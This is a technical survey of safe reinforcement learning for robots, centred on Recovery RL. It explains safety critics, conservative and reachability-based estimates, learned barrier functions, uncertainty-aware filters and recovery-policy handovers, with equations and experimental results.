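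A policy that minimises estimated risk makes this worse. Suppose 100 candidate actions each carry a true risk of 0.5, and the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.15. On average, the lowest of the 100 estimates is about 0.12. A policy that picks the action with the lowest estimate is picking the one whose risk the network underestimates most. That action will pass a threshold of 0.2 and still collide half the time. Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al.) trains its recovery policy to minimise the critic's estimate, so that policy can fail in this way.

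As a precaution, they train two critics and use the larger estimate. This helps when only one network is wrong, but two networks trained on the same recordings may well both be wrong about the missing action, since neither has seen it.

Online training corrects the critic's underestimates of risk more reliably than its overestimates. If the critic underestimates an action's risk, the robot may take the action and collide, which provides a new training example. If the critic overestimates the risk, the robot avoids the action and may never collect evidence that it was safe. A cautious critic therefore reduces collisions but can permanently prevent the robot from using some useful movements.

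### Raising the estimates with Conservative Safety Critics

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, accept this trade and deliberately bias the critic towards high risk. Their training objective adds two terms to the usual loss:

$$\min_{Q}\;\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

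Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the stored data, y is the target from the risk equation and α sets the strength of the bias. The first term has a minus sign, so minimising the objective raises the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose. The second term lowers the estimates for actions in the data. The two effects cancel where the policy behaves as the data does, but the first is stronger where the policy favours actions that are rare in the data, so the estimates for those actions rise.

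For a critic that stores a separate value for every state and action, setting the derivative to zero shows how large the correction is. If β(a|s) is the share of recorded actions in state s that were a, the result is

$$Q(s,a)=y+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

If α = 0.1 and the policy chooses an action half the time, but that action makes up only 5% of the recordings, the correction raises its predicted collision risk by 0.9. That is enough to trigger almost any alarm. If the policy instead chooses the action 5% of the time and it makes up half of the recordings, the correction lowers the prediction by 0.09. The correction can therefore be negative for a single action, but its average over the policy's own choices never is.

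The negative corrections matter for the kind of data Recovery RL uses. A script that steers at obstacles records mostly dangerous actions. A sensible policy seldom chooses these actions, so the objective lowers their collision estimates by up to α. An engineer with such recordings should keep α small enough that the estimate for a known collision course stays above the threshold.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapted the objective from conservative Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning method, and reversed the sign of α. The original method estimates reward, and it lowers the estimates for the policy's actions so that unfamiliar actions do not look better than they are. A safety critic estimates risk, so an unfamiliar action looks better than it is when its estimate is too low, and the reversed sign raises the estimates instead. Without the sign change, the objective would make unfamiliar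 actions look safe.

Before each step, Bharadhwaj and colleagues sample up to 100 actions from the policy and execute the one with the lowest collision estimate, even if it is not below the threshold. Picking the lowest of 100 estimates makes the selection error described above more likely, so the upward bias has to be large enough to offset it.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method in five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs. It reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task performance. One of those earlier methods measured uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, instead of biasing the estimates. That method also reached almost zero failures, but later in training. They also proved an upper bound on the probability of failure under certain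 assumptions.

Quite a few failures occurred even with the permitted failure rate set to 0. The paper attributes them mainly to the critic's errors early in training. After about 500 episodes, the failure rate fell below the set limit. In the main experiments, the critic had no offline data to start from, so it had to learn to recognize failures from the ones that occurred during training.

### Choosing the policy that the critic evaluates

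A safety critic can also be too cautious by accident. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) describes how this happens in its method, Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL). SQRL's critic follows the same equation as Recovery RL's, but its loss takes the next action from the recorded run instead of sampling a new one from the policy. Training therefore never requires an estimate for an action that nobody tried, but the critic learns how dangerous the recorded behaviour was, and the robot's current policy may behave differently.

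The difference is large if the data come from a whole training run. Early in the run, the policy is close to random, so a robot may take a careful step and then crash because of a nearly random action. The critic then learns that the careful step was dangerous. Removing the early data would fix this, but it would also remove most of the crashes needed to train the critic.

Srinivasan and colleagues solve the problem by training the critic on a policy that the critic itself restricts:

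$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,\mathbf{1}\big(\hat Q(s,a)\le\epsilon\big)}{\sum_{b}\pi(b\mid s)\,\mathbf{1}\big(\hat Q(s,b)\le\epsilon\big)}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The restricted policy therefore drops every action whose estimated risk is above the threshold ε and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

If the policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the critic rejects the first, the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25. In every round of pretraining, the robot runs several new episodes under this restricted policy. The critic learns from those episodes, while the task policy learns from all the experience. The restricted policy is likely to continue carefully after a careful step, so the critic correctly gives that step a low collision estimate. The formula is undefined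 when the critic rejects every action, and Recovery RL's separate recovery policy would be useful in that case.

The pretraining takes place where failures do little harm, for example in simulation, at low speed or with a person standing by. Srinivasan and colleagues then train the robot on a new task with the critic in place. They tested SQRL on a navigation task, a walking quadruped and a five-fingered hand, and report substantially fewer falls, dropped objects and similar incidents than with standard methods.

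However, their remedy requires new episodes throughout pretraining. An engineer with a fixed set of recordings cannot observe what would have happened under a more careful policy. The engineer must either use the recorded next actions, which makes the predictor too cautious, or sample new ones, which may make it underestimate the collision risk of unfamiliar actions.

### Reachability values and whether a collision is still avoidable

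Some methods ask whether the robot could still avoid a collision if it did its best, whatever its present policy would do. The approach comes from control theory, where it goes by the name of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. It starts from a margin ℓ(s), which is positive in safe states and negative in forbidden ones. For collisions, the margin is usually the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value of a state is

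$$V(s)=\min\left\{\ell(s),\;\max_{a}V(f(s,a))\right\}$$

where f(s, a) is the state that action a leads to. The minimum keeps the worst margin along the way, and the maximum assumes that the robot always takes the best available action. V(s) is therefore the smallest clearance the robot will have if it tries as hard as it can to stay clear. If V(s) is negative, a collision is unavoidable, which makes s a dead end in the sense that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use.

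The simulated car shows how V differs from a safety critic. When the car is 60 cm from the obstacle and heading straight at it, V is positive because a sharp turn would still clear it. At 40 cm, V is negative because the car can no longer turn tightly enough. Neither value depends on what the policy would do. At 60 cm, a safety critic would output almost zero for a policy that always turns in time, but a high risk for a policy that never turns, provided the critic's discount factor is high enough to count a collision that far ahead.

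The equation contains no discount, so in principle V becomes negative at exactly the point where the robot can no longer escape. It has the same weakness as a safety critic with γ_risk = 1, because a constant below every margin satisfies it everywhere. Researchers therefore train on a discounted version:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\min\left\{\ell(s),\;\max_{a}V(f(s,a))\right\}$$

The discount again limits how early the warning comes. Suppose the margin is +1 in safe states and −1 in forbidden ones, and a collision k steps ahead is unavoidable. The equation then gives $V=1-2\gamma^{k}$, which is negative only when $\gamma^{k}$ exceeds 0.5. The warning therefore comes at most 6 steps ahead with γ = 0.9 and 68 steps ahead with γ = 0.99, the same as for a safety critic with the same discount and a threshold of 0.5. The car needs 11 steps, so 0.9 would be too low.

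Learning V from recordings also raises the problem of missing actions again, because the recordings don't cover every action. Training uses the maximum value over the possible actions, which tends to select actions whose safety the network has overestimated. Methods that learn reachability values offline differ mainly in how they handle this maximum.

### Control barrier functions learned from recordings

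Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, remove the search during training. Their method learns a control barrier function B(x), which is positive in safe states x and negative in unsafe ones. At each moment, it restricts how fast B may fall:

$$\dot B(x,u)+\kappa(B(x))\ge 0$$

Here u is the action, $\dot B$ is the rate at which B changes, and κ is an increasing function that equals zero when B does. If B is the distance to a wall in metres and κ(B) = 2B, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s from 1 m away, but only 0.2 m/s from 10 cm away. The robot slows down as it gets closer and never crosses the boundary, provided B is correct and the robot can always find an action that meets the condition.

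Applying the barrier means solving a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program, at every step. The solution is the action closest to the task policy's proposed action among those that satisfy the inequality. A slightly unsafe action therefore needs only a slight change, whereas a safety critic with a threshold can only accept or reject it.

Tayal and colleagues train the barrier on the discounted reachability equation, but they replace the maximum over all actions with the outcome of the recorded action. On its own, this would tie the barrier to the quality of the recorded behaviour. A state in front of an obstacle would look bad if the recorded driver often failed to turn, even though turning was possible. They compensate with an expectile loss, where y is the target minus the estimate:

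$$\mathcal{L}^{\tau}(y)=\left|\tau-\mathbf{1}(y<0)\right|y^2$$

With τ = 0.5, the loss is an ordinary squared error, and the network learns the average outcome. Raising τ to 0.9 weights underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates. If half of the recordings from a state led to a value of 0 and half to a value of 1, the network would then learn 0.9 instead of 0.5. The barrier moves towards the best recorded outcome, and the network never has to evaluate an action outside the data.

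This is optimistic, but only about recorded actions. The optimism is justified if the good outcomes came from better choices that the robot can repeat. If they came from luck, such as a wheel slipping the right way, the barrier will be too high. Tayal and colleagues acknowledge that random disturbances can produce misleadingly good outcomes, so they use an expectile instead of the single best outcome.

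The quadratic program also requires an estimate of how an action changes B, so V-OCBF trains a model of the robot's movements on the same recordings and uses it only when the robot is running. In one test, a simulated vehicle had to avoid a fixed obstacle, and a policy trained to copy the recordings proposed the actions. Without a filter, 48.9% of episodes were safe. With V-OCBF, 98.3% were safe, and replacing the learned movement model with the true one raised this only to 99.5%. When the learned model was also used to train the barrier, 94.6% were safe, which supports keeping it out of training. Three earlier barrier methods that learn from offline data reached between 92.5% and 93.6%.

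Nearly one episode in fifty was still unsafe, and according to the paper, nobody has formally verified the learned barrier. The other main tests required simulated walkers and swimmers to stay below a speed limit, so only the vehicle task concerned collisions. The policy that the barrier filtered copied the recordings and tended to stay near them, so the test involved little of the distribution shift that online training causes.

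### Filters that work from images and flag the unfamiliar

Computing any of these values requires knowing the state, but a camera image does not give distances directly. Nakamura and colleagues first train a world model, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state. They then train a classifier to separate safe latent states from failures and use its output as the margin ℓ. They compute the reachability value inside the world model, so the robot does not have to collide again to learn which actions are dangerous. Li and colleagues also predict failures with a world model in Failure-Aware RL.

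Nakamura and colleagues recorded 2,000 runs of the simulated car with random steering. They limited the world model's predictions to 25 steps at a time because longer ones drift away from the data. They report that the learned monitor reached an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 would mean no missed or false alarms. In tests against a policy trained by imitation, the filter reduced safety failures by 63.6%. It also kept a real Franka arm from spilling an open bag of sweets while a person steered the arm. Spilling is a failure that would be hard to express as a distance.

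The world model can be wrong where it lacks data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a car must stay out of two regions, but the recordings never show it entering one of them. When the model simulated the car driving into that region, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place outside. A filter trained on such predictions would allow the manoeuvre. Checking whether the predicted state resembles the recorded data would not reveal the error, because the false prediction looked like an ordinary safe state.

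Seo and colleagues therefore check the transition that produced the prediction by training an ensemble of networks to predict the next latent state and measuring how much their predictions disagree. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, the situation is noisy but familiar, and disagreement stays near zero. If each network confidently predicts something different, the recorded data was not enough to determine the outcome, and disagreement is high.

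Conformal prediction uses held-out recordings to set the threshold for how much disagreement is too much. It guarantees that a chosen share of familiar transitions, say 95%, will stay below the threshold, but not that unfamiliar transitions will exceed it, since nobody has examples of them to calibrate on. The networks could also agree on a wrong prediction.

The filter then treats any transition above the threshold as a failure, like a collision, and the reachability calculation steers the robot away from states that lead there. Seo and colleagues tested the filter on three tasks with camera images in simulation and on a Franka arm, including one in which a person steered the arm in a game of Jenga. They report that it detected risks early and proposed safe, familiar actions instead. A human operator or a finished policy can work within these limits, but a robot training online has to try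 some unfamiliar actions to improve. The engineer would therefore have to widen the familiar region as new data come in, or accept a policy that stays close to the recordings.

In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tested a filter without such a check on unfamiliar robots. They trained a single reachability critic on four two-armed robots in simulation and tested it on a fifth, rotating which robot they left out. Training began with recorded runs and continued with new ones. Without the filter, a planner that ignored an added obstacle hit it in 64.1% of episodes. The filter lowered this to 39.8% on robots included in training and to 49.8% on robots left out. On one of the five, the Piper, collisions rose from 51.6% to 56.0% when they left it out of training.

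The filter also reduced the share of episodes in which the robot completed its task, from 32.2% to 23.7% on familiar robots and 29.4% on unfamiliar ones. Tabbara and colleagues describe the remaining collision rates as relatively high, and they have not yet tested the method on hardware. The simulated robots chose an action every 40 ms, but one pass through the networks took 73 ms on the researchers' graphics card. A simulator can pause during that time, but a real arm would keep moving for almost two steps before the filter responded.

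## Recovery RL: handing control to a recovery policy during online training

A warning prevents a collision only if the robot then acts differently. In Recovery RL, the recovery policy selects the alternative action. Thananjeyan and colleagues call the task policy and the recovery policy together the composite policy, which selects every action the robot takes.

In Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues kept the task policy separate from the recovery policy because a single network trained to both earn reward and avoid collisions must trade one against the other. The task policy maximises reward alone, so an engineer can train it with any standard algorithm. They used Soft Actor-Critic.

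### One action's path through the loop

Before online training, the program trains the critic and the recovery policy on the offline data. It then copies that data into a safety buffer and creates an empty task buffer. From then on, it repeats five steps:

1. The task policy proposes an action for the current state.
2. The safety critic estimates the risk of that action.
3. If the estimate is at most ε_risk, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, the recovery policy supplies a different action and the robot executes that one.
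4. The program stores the result in both buffers.
5. The program updates the task policy from the task buffer, and the critic and the recovery policy from the safety buffer.

In Navigation 2, for example, a simulated point robot starts about 50 units to the left of a goal at the origin. Its reward is the negative of its distance to the goal, and the risk threshold is 0.2. Suppose the robot has reached (−20, 0) and an obstacle lies just to its right. The task policy proposes moving one unit to the right, directly toward the goal.

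The two copies of the critic estimate the risk of this move at 0.24 and 0.31. The program uses the larger value, which exceeds 0.2, so it discards the move. The recovery policy outputs a move of one unit up, which takes the robot to (−20, 1). Its distance to the goal is now 20.02, so the reward is −20.02.

The program then writes two different records of this one event:

| Buffer | State | Action | Next state | Outcome |
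|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task buffer | (−20, 0) | right | (−20, 1) | reward −20.02 |
| Safety buffer | (−20, 0) | up | (−20, 1) | collision label 0 |

Finally, the program draws 1,000 transitions from the safety buffer to update the critic and a smaller batch from the task buffer to update the task policy. If the critic had rated the move to the right as safe enough, both records would contain the same action. If the robot had hit something, the episode would have ended, and the safety buffer would have gained another example of a collision.

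### Why the task buffer stores an action the robot never took

The record in the task buffer pairs the action "right" with a move upwards. This is wrong as physics, but it correctly describes what happens when the task policy proposes "right" at that spot. Thananjeyan and colleagues treat the recovery policy as part of the environment, with its own transition probabilities:

$$P'(s'\mid s,a)=\begin{cases}P(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\le\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}\\ P(s'\mid s,a^{\text{rec}}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

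A safe action has its usual effect, but a risky one has the effect of the recovery action $a^{\text{rec}}$. Action relabelling means recording the proposed action in place of the executed one.

If the task buffer stored "up" instead, the task policy's Q-function would learn the value of moving up, but it would have no data on what happens when the policy proposes "right" in front of the obstacle. It would estimate the value of "right" from other places, where moving right brought the robot closer to the goal. The task policy would keep proposing "right", the recovery policy would keep replacing it, and the robot could stay in front of the obstacle until time ran out.

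With relabelling, the Q-function can learn that the proposed action makes no progress. A robot stuck at a distance of 20 receives a reward of −20 per step, which adds up to −2,000 if the reward discount is 0.99 and the episode never ends. A detour that takes 40 steps at an average distance of 15 has a total penalty of less than 600. Once the Q-function reflects this difference, the task policy starts to propose the detour, and the recovery policy intervenes less often. Without relabelling, Recovery RL rarely completed the Object Extraction task.

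The safety buffer must store the executed action. If it stored the proposed action, "right", with a collision label of 0, the critic would learn that driving at the obstacle is harmless.

Relabelled records can go out of date because the critic and the recovery policy keep changing. A later critic may rate the same move to the right as safe enough to execute, or a later recovery policy may send the robot down instead of up, while the old record stays in the buffer. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that the task policy therefore trains in an environment that changes during training, sometimes within one episode. Their informal argument that the task policy still improves in the usual way assumes that the critic and the recovery policy stop changing after pretraining.

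### Two ways to choose a recovery action

Thananjeyan and colleagues built two kinds of recovery policy. The model-free kind is a neural network that takes the state and outputs one action, and it is trained to lower the critic's estimate for that action. It always outputs the same action for a given state, because exploring randomly near an obstacle would risk the collisions it is meant to prevent.

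The model-based kind first learns from the recordings how the robot moves in response to commands. When the critic raises an alarm, the program uses this dynamics model to simulate many possible sequences of actions and adds up the critic's estimates along each one:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{H}\hat Q_{\text{risk}}(\hat s_{t+i},a_{t+i})\right]$$

$\hat s_{t+i}$ is the state that the model predicts i steps ahead, and H is the number of steps it predicts, between 5 and 15 depending on the task. The program draws 400 candidate sequences, keeps the 40 with the lowest total risk, and draws new candidates similar to those, for five rounds in total. The robot executes only the first action of the best sequence. If the critic still rates the task policy's next proposed action as too risky, the program plans again from the new state.

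The planner simulates about 2,000 sequences for each action, which takes far more computation than the model-free policy's single pass through a network. But the planner relies less on any one estimate. If the critic mistakenly gives a dangerous action a low value, the model-free policy may choose it. The planner also counts the risk of the states that follow, which may be high enough to rule the action out. It still depends on the accuracy of its dynamics model.

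In the navigation tasks, both kinds of recovery policy did well. In the two Object Extraction tasks, where the gripper has to touch things, the planner clearly beat earlier methods, while the model-free policy did much worse than the planner. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates for errors in the critic, but did not test this separately. They ran only the model-free policy on the physical da Vinci robot, so they showed the planner's advantage in manipulation only in simulation.

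### What the threshold does to learning

With a risk threshold of 0, the recovery policy would execute every action, because the critic's output is always above 0. The robot would probably stay safe, but the task policy could not learn from the task buffer, because the outcomes stored there would not depend on the actions it proposed. An accurate critic never outputs more than γ_risk unless the robot is already in a forbidden state, so with γ_risk at 0.65, any threshold of 0.65 or more would switch the recovery policy off.

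The threshold determines how early the recovery policy takes over. With γ_risk at 0.65, a threshold of 0.2 gives at most three steps' warning of a collision that is certain to happen. A threshold of 0.1 extends this maximum to five steps, and a threshold of 0.5 reduces it to one.

If the threshold is too high, the recovery policy often takes over too late to prevent the collision, which cuts the episode short. If the threshold is too low, the recovery policy interrupts harmless actions. It ignores the task, so it may push the robot away from a goal near an obstacle, however good the task policy becomes. The critic's overestimates of collision risk also persist, because the robot never tries the rejected actions.

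Thananjeyan and colleagues tested several thresholds on Object Extraction with the planning recovery policy. With γ_risk fixed, Recovery RL kept violations fairly low across these thresholds without losing much task performance. Methods that add a penalty for violations were more sensitive to the size of the penalty. However, the best threshold for Recovery RL ranged from 0.05 to 0.35 across their tasks, and they found it by repeating online training with different settings, which would cause collisions each time on a physical robot.

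### The experiments of 2020

Thananjeyan and colleagues evaluated Recovery RL in six simulated tasks, running each method ten times per task. Three were navigation tasks in which the robot was given its position, one was a maze in which it was given only images, and two were the Object Extraction tasks. They also ran each method three times on the physical da Vinci robot.

They compared Recovery RL with six other methods. One ignored collisions, and another subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation. The remaining four used a safety critic to change how the task policy learns. Lagrangian relaxation, for example, trains the policy to minimise

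$$L_{\text{policy}}+\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\big]-\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}\right)$$

The first term is the usual training loss. The second raises the loss when the estimated risk exceeds the limit, and the algorithm increases the weight λ while it does. SQRL, by Srinivasan and colleagues, adds a filter that redraws the action until the critic accepts it.

All four competing methods with a critic pretrained it in the same way as Recovery RL, on the same offline data about the obstacles. Comparing them with Recovery RL therefore mainly tests how each method uses the critic. The penalty method and the method that ignored collisions had no critic and did not use the data.

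The main measure was the number of successes divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to each to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in the simulated tasks. The other methods often completed the task about as many times, but with many more violations. In the Object Extraction task with a moving obstacle, Recovery RL completed the task less often than the best competitor.

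On the da Vinci robot, Recovery RL's ratio was 3 times better than that of the next best method. It was compared there only with Lagrangian relaxation and the method that ignored collisions. Recovery RL also had more successes and fewer violations than these two in the second experiment, with the invisible stay-out zone. Each method was run only three times, but the result comes from a real arm and a learner that saw only small camera images.

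To find out which parts of Recovery RL mattered, Thananjeyan and colleagues removed them one at a time on the Object Extraction task. Performance dropped sharply when they skipped offline pretraining of the critic and the recovery policy, but much less when they kept the pretraining and stopped updating both components online. Most of the benefit in this task therefore came from pretraining. The recordings came from a noisy controller that reached for the same red block, so they covered the dangerous situations of online training unusually well. A robot with less suitable recordings would probably depend more on the online updates.

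### Dead ends and the best attainable safety

A recovery policy cannot help once the robot is in a dead end, a state from which every action sequence leads to a violation. It has to take over before the robot enters one, but taking over any earlier than that restricts exploration unnecessarily. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues designed their method, DEA-RRL, around the boundary between dead ends and states from which the robot can still avoid a violation.

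The Recovery RL paper illustrates the problem with a learner driver who keeps leaving the road in narrow lanes. The driver concludes that narrow lanes are dangerous, avoids them, and never learns to drive in them. If an expert in the car could take over at the last moment, the learner could practise there safely. The safety of the lane would then depend on the expert's skill.

Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk of a collision if the robot continues with its current behaviour after a move. In the earlier example, the robot is two steps from a wall and its policy moves forward half the time. The next forward move then has a risk of 0.211, so a threshold of 0.2 blocks it. DEA-RRL's critic instead estimates the risk if the recovery policy takes over after the move. One turn would still avoid the wall, so the risk is 0 and the robot may proceed. Only the following forward move, which would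 hit the wall, has a high risk.

The threshold is easy to choose in an environment without randomness. From any state that is not a dead end, some action leads to another such state, so the lowest attainable risk is 0. If every dead end leads to a violation within $H$ steps, an action that enters one has a risk of at least $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{H}$. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.9$ and $H = 5$, this minimum is 0.59. No action has a risk between 0 and 0.59, so a threshold of 0.59 rejects exactly the actions that enter a dead end.

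The proof does not cover slipping, which happens on real robots. If an action has a 10% chance of sliding the robot into a dead end that takes the full five steps to end in a collision, its risk is about 0.06, well below the threshold, so the action is allowed. After 20 such actions, the chance that the robot has entered a dead end is 88%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a small threshold in practice. Letting the robot go closer to the boundary also requires a recovery policy that is as good as the critic assumes.

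The recovery policy and its critic are trained together on the offline data, without any input from the task policy. The critic uses the expectile loss described for V-OCBF, which shifts its estimates towards the best recorded outcomes without evaluating actions missing from the data. The recovery policy may still try one of those missing actions, because an action with an unknown outcome is better than one known to end in a violation.

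During online training, DEA-RRL freezes both the critic and the recovery policy. The same rule then applies whenever the task policy proposes a given action in a given state, so the relabelled records in the task buffer stay valid and the task policy trains in a stable environment. However, the critic cannot learn from new collisions, so if the recordings missed a hazard, the robot can hit it repeatedly until the task policy learns from the lost reward to avoid it.

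Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested DEA-RRL in five simulated navigation tasks, where entering a forbidden area counts as a violation and ends the episode. They adjusted the thresholds so that the methods would end up with similarly safe policies.

| Task | Violations during training: no constraints | Violations: Recovery RL | Violations: DEA-RRL | Final return: no constraints | Return: Recovery RL | Return: DEA-RRL |
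|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 1,642 | 311 | 119 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| DynamicEnv | 3,330 | 92 | 86 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 20.8 |
| PointGoal1 | 12,375 | 408 | 236 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 14.1 |
| CarGoal1 | 14,850 | 1,006 | 786 | 16.7 | 1.8 | 15.4 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 31,450 | 546 | 706 | 17.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Recovery RL prevented most violations in every task, but it lost more than half of the return in all except StaticEnv. The recovery policy was in control so often that the task policy learned little. DEA-RRL intervened much less and kept most of the return in four tasks, but it had more violations than Recovery RL in DoggoGoal1, which has the most complex robot. In PointGoal1, lowering the threshold reduced both violations and reward for both methods. At the same threshold, DEA-RRL earned far more reward than Recovery RL with similar safety.

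The comparison may overstate the difference from the original Recovery RL. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe Recovery RL's critic as estimating the task policy's risk, but Thananjeyan and colleagues write that they train it for the composite policy, which includes the rescues. A successful rescue lowers the estimated risk of the states before it, so a critic trained this way should estimate lower risk than the one in the table.

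A frozen critic and recovery policy can also protect a policy that trained without them. In PointGoal1, a policy trained without constraints violated them in 75% of test episodes. With DEA-RRL's components added, it had no violations in 500 episodes, and its return fell from 12.6 to 10.6. With Recovery RL's components, it had violations in about 12% of episodes, and its return fell to 5.5.

### A robot that has to touch the walls

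Zhang, Solak and colleagues built SRL-VIC for their blind maze task by combining Recovery RL with variable impedance control. Variable impedance control makes the arm behave as if a spring connected it to its target position, and the task policy chooses the spring's stiffness as well as the next move.

If a wall blocks a 30 mm move along one axis, the stopped arm presses on it with 9 N at a stiffness of 300 N/m and with 30 N at 1,000 N/m. Low stiffness protects the walls, but the robot also needs enough force to push three heavy balls out of its way. The researchers gave the safety critic only force and torque readings, without the robot's position, so that the critic would not memorise where the walls were.

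The SRL-VIC paper compares its method with three alternatives in simulation, with three runs of 1,500 episodes each. One alternative varied the stiffness but had no recovery policy. The other two had a recovery policy but kept the stiffness fixed, at 300 N/m in one and 1,000 N/m in the other.

The soft arm, at 300 N/m, had the fewest violations because it could not press hard enough to cause damage, but for the same reason it got stuck at the balls and could not finish the maze. SRL-VIC had the next fewest violations and the most successes. The version without a recovery policy came second overall, ahead of both versions that had a recovery policy but fixed stiffness. In this task, letting the robot adjust its stiffness helped at least as much as letting a recovery policy take over.

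The researchers set γ_risk to 0.65 and the risk threshold to 0.7, which raises a question about how often the recovery policy acted. Under the risk equation as written, the risk never exceeds 0.65 outside a forbidden state, so an accurate critic would never trigger the recovery policy. The settings make sense if each label describes the state after the action. The risk is then 1 for an action that immediately causes a violation and 0.65 for one that makes a violation certain a step later. The recovery policy would step in only just before a violation, which may suit a task that requires contact.

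All exploration took place in simulation. The finished policy completed all 100 simulated test runs without a violation. After the researchers retrained it with noisy sensor readings, it also completed all six trials on a real arm. In a real maze of a different shape, it did not find the exit but stayed within the force limit.

A decision in this task can take a while to carry out, and a move that looked safe at the start may become dangerous partway through. In *Bresa*, Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani (2025) therefore moved the safety critic into the fast control loop. In their navigation task, the controller divides each move of up to 3 units into steps of 0.2, so the critic checks a full-length move up to 15 times. If the risk exceeds the threshold, the robot abandons the rest of the move and the recovery policy takes over. Zhang et al. report significantly fewer violations than with a critic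 that checks only once per decision.

After this change, a critic pretrained on full-size moves performed poorly on tiny ones, so Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani shrank a quarter of the recorded moves in the navigation task to the size of one control step. They also stored the distance the robot actually moved instead of the planned distance, because an interrupted move covers only part of the planned distance. This worked better in preliminary tests.

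### Successors with better-informed handovers

Recovery RL relies on the recovery policy making the robot safer when it takes over, but *SafeExplorer* shows that a weak recovery policy can do the opposite. The study adapted Recovery RL's relabelling to an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from its latest experience, and trained three simulated walking robots, counting falls instead of collisions. On a four-legged robot whose recovery policy succeeded in 97 to 100% of test rescues, the adapted method reduced falls during training from 17,458 to 1,753. On another robot, whose recovery policy succeeded in only 70 to 91%, falls rose from 37,600 to 51,987.

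According to the paper, a robot that relies on an unreliable recovery policy keeps returning to dangerous states because it never learns to avoid them. However, the adapted version is a poor test of Recovery RL as a whole because it has no safety critic and hands over control whenever the robot's height or tilt leaves a preset range. Outside that range, the recovery policy takes over whatever action the task policy proposes, so relabelling there cannot teach the task policy which action to avoid. The paper recommends measuring how often the recovery policy succeeds before using it in training, and this advice applies to both designs.

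*SAC-Loco* (2025) builds that measurement into the critic of a four-legged robot. The program starts the robot in dangerous states, lets the safe policy try to rescue it, and labels each state by whether the rescue worked. The critic, a network trained on these labels, then decides when to switch from the normal policy to the safe one. As in DEA-RRL, the estimate depends on what the safe policy can achieve. But the critic rates states, not actions, so it can react only after the robot has entered a risky state, whereas Recovery RL can reject the action that would lead there. SAC-Loco also uses the switching on a robot that is already trained, so its results don't show how many falls the method would prevent during training.

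A critic can also give a low estimate simply because it has no relevant data. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, hand control to the recovery policy when the estimated risk is high or when the critic has too little evidence for its estimate. Their critic outputs four numbers for each state and action. One is the risk estimate m on a transformed scale, and the other three determine its uncertainty:

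$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

ν grows with the amount of evidence behind the estimate, while α and β describe how widely the training targets scatter. With α = 2 and β = 0.5, the uncertainty is 0.5 when ν = 1 and 0.05 when ν = 10. In their experiment with a real robot, the limit was 0.45, so the first estimate would trigger the recovery policy even if the predicted risk were close to zero. One pass through the network yields both values. On the real robot it took 2.6 ms, compared with 8.2 ms for an ensemble of critics.

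In one experiment, a Franka arm learned to plug a USB connector into a motherboard without pressing too hard or touching protected areas. The recovery policy learned beforehand from 200 human demonstrations of escaping near-failures. Each method trained on the robot in three separate three-hour sessions.

| Method | Unsafe events per session | Success of the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 56 | 71% |
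| Recovery when a conventional critic predicts high risk | 35 | 68% |
| Recovery when SEVI's critic predicts high risk | 32 | 66% |
| Recovery when SEVI's critic predicts high risk or is uncertain | 15 | 83% |

All three methods with recovery used the same recovery policy, so the differences between them in the table come from how they decide when to hand over control. Accounting for uncertainty in that decision halved the unsafe events and raised the success rate. The full method also had the fewest unsafe events in the two simulated tasks, but its improvement over the conventional critic was smaller, at 30% and 13%.

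Shithil and Liu also found an easier way to set the thresholds. They calibrated both thresholds on 50 successful and 50 failed runs before online training began, then kept them fixed. Changing both by 20% altered the success rate by less than 9% in every task. This method still requires failed runs, but the engineer does not have to repeat the whole online training for each candidate threshold.

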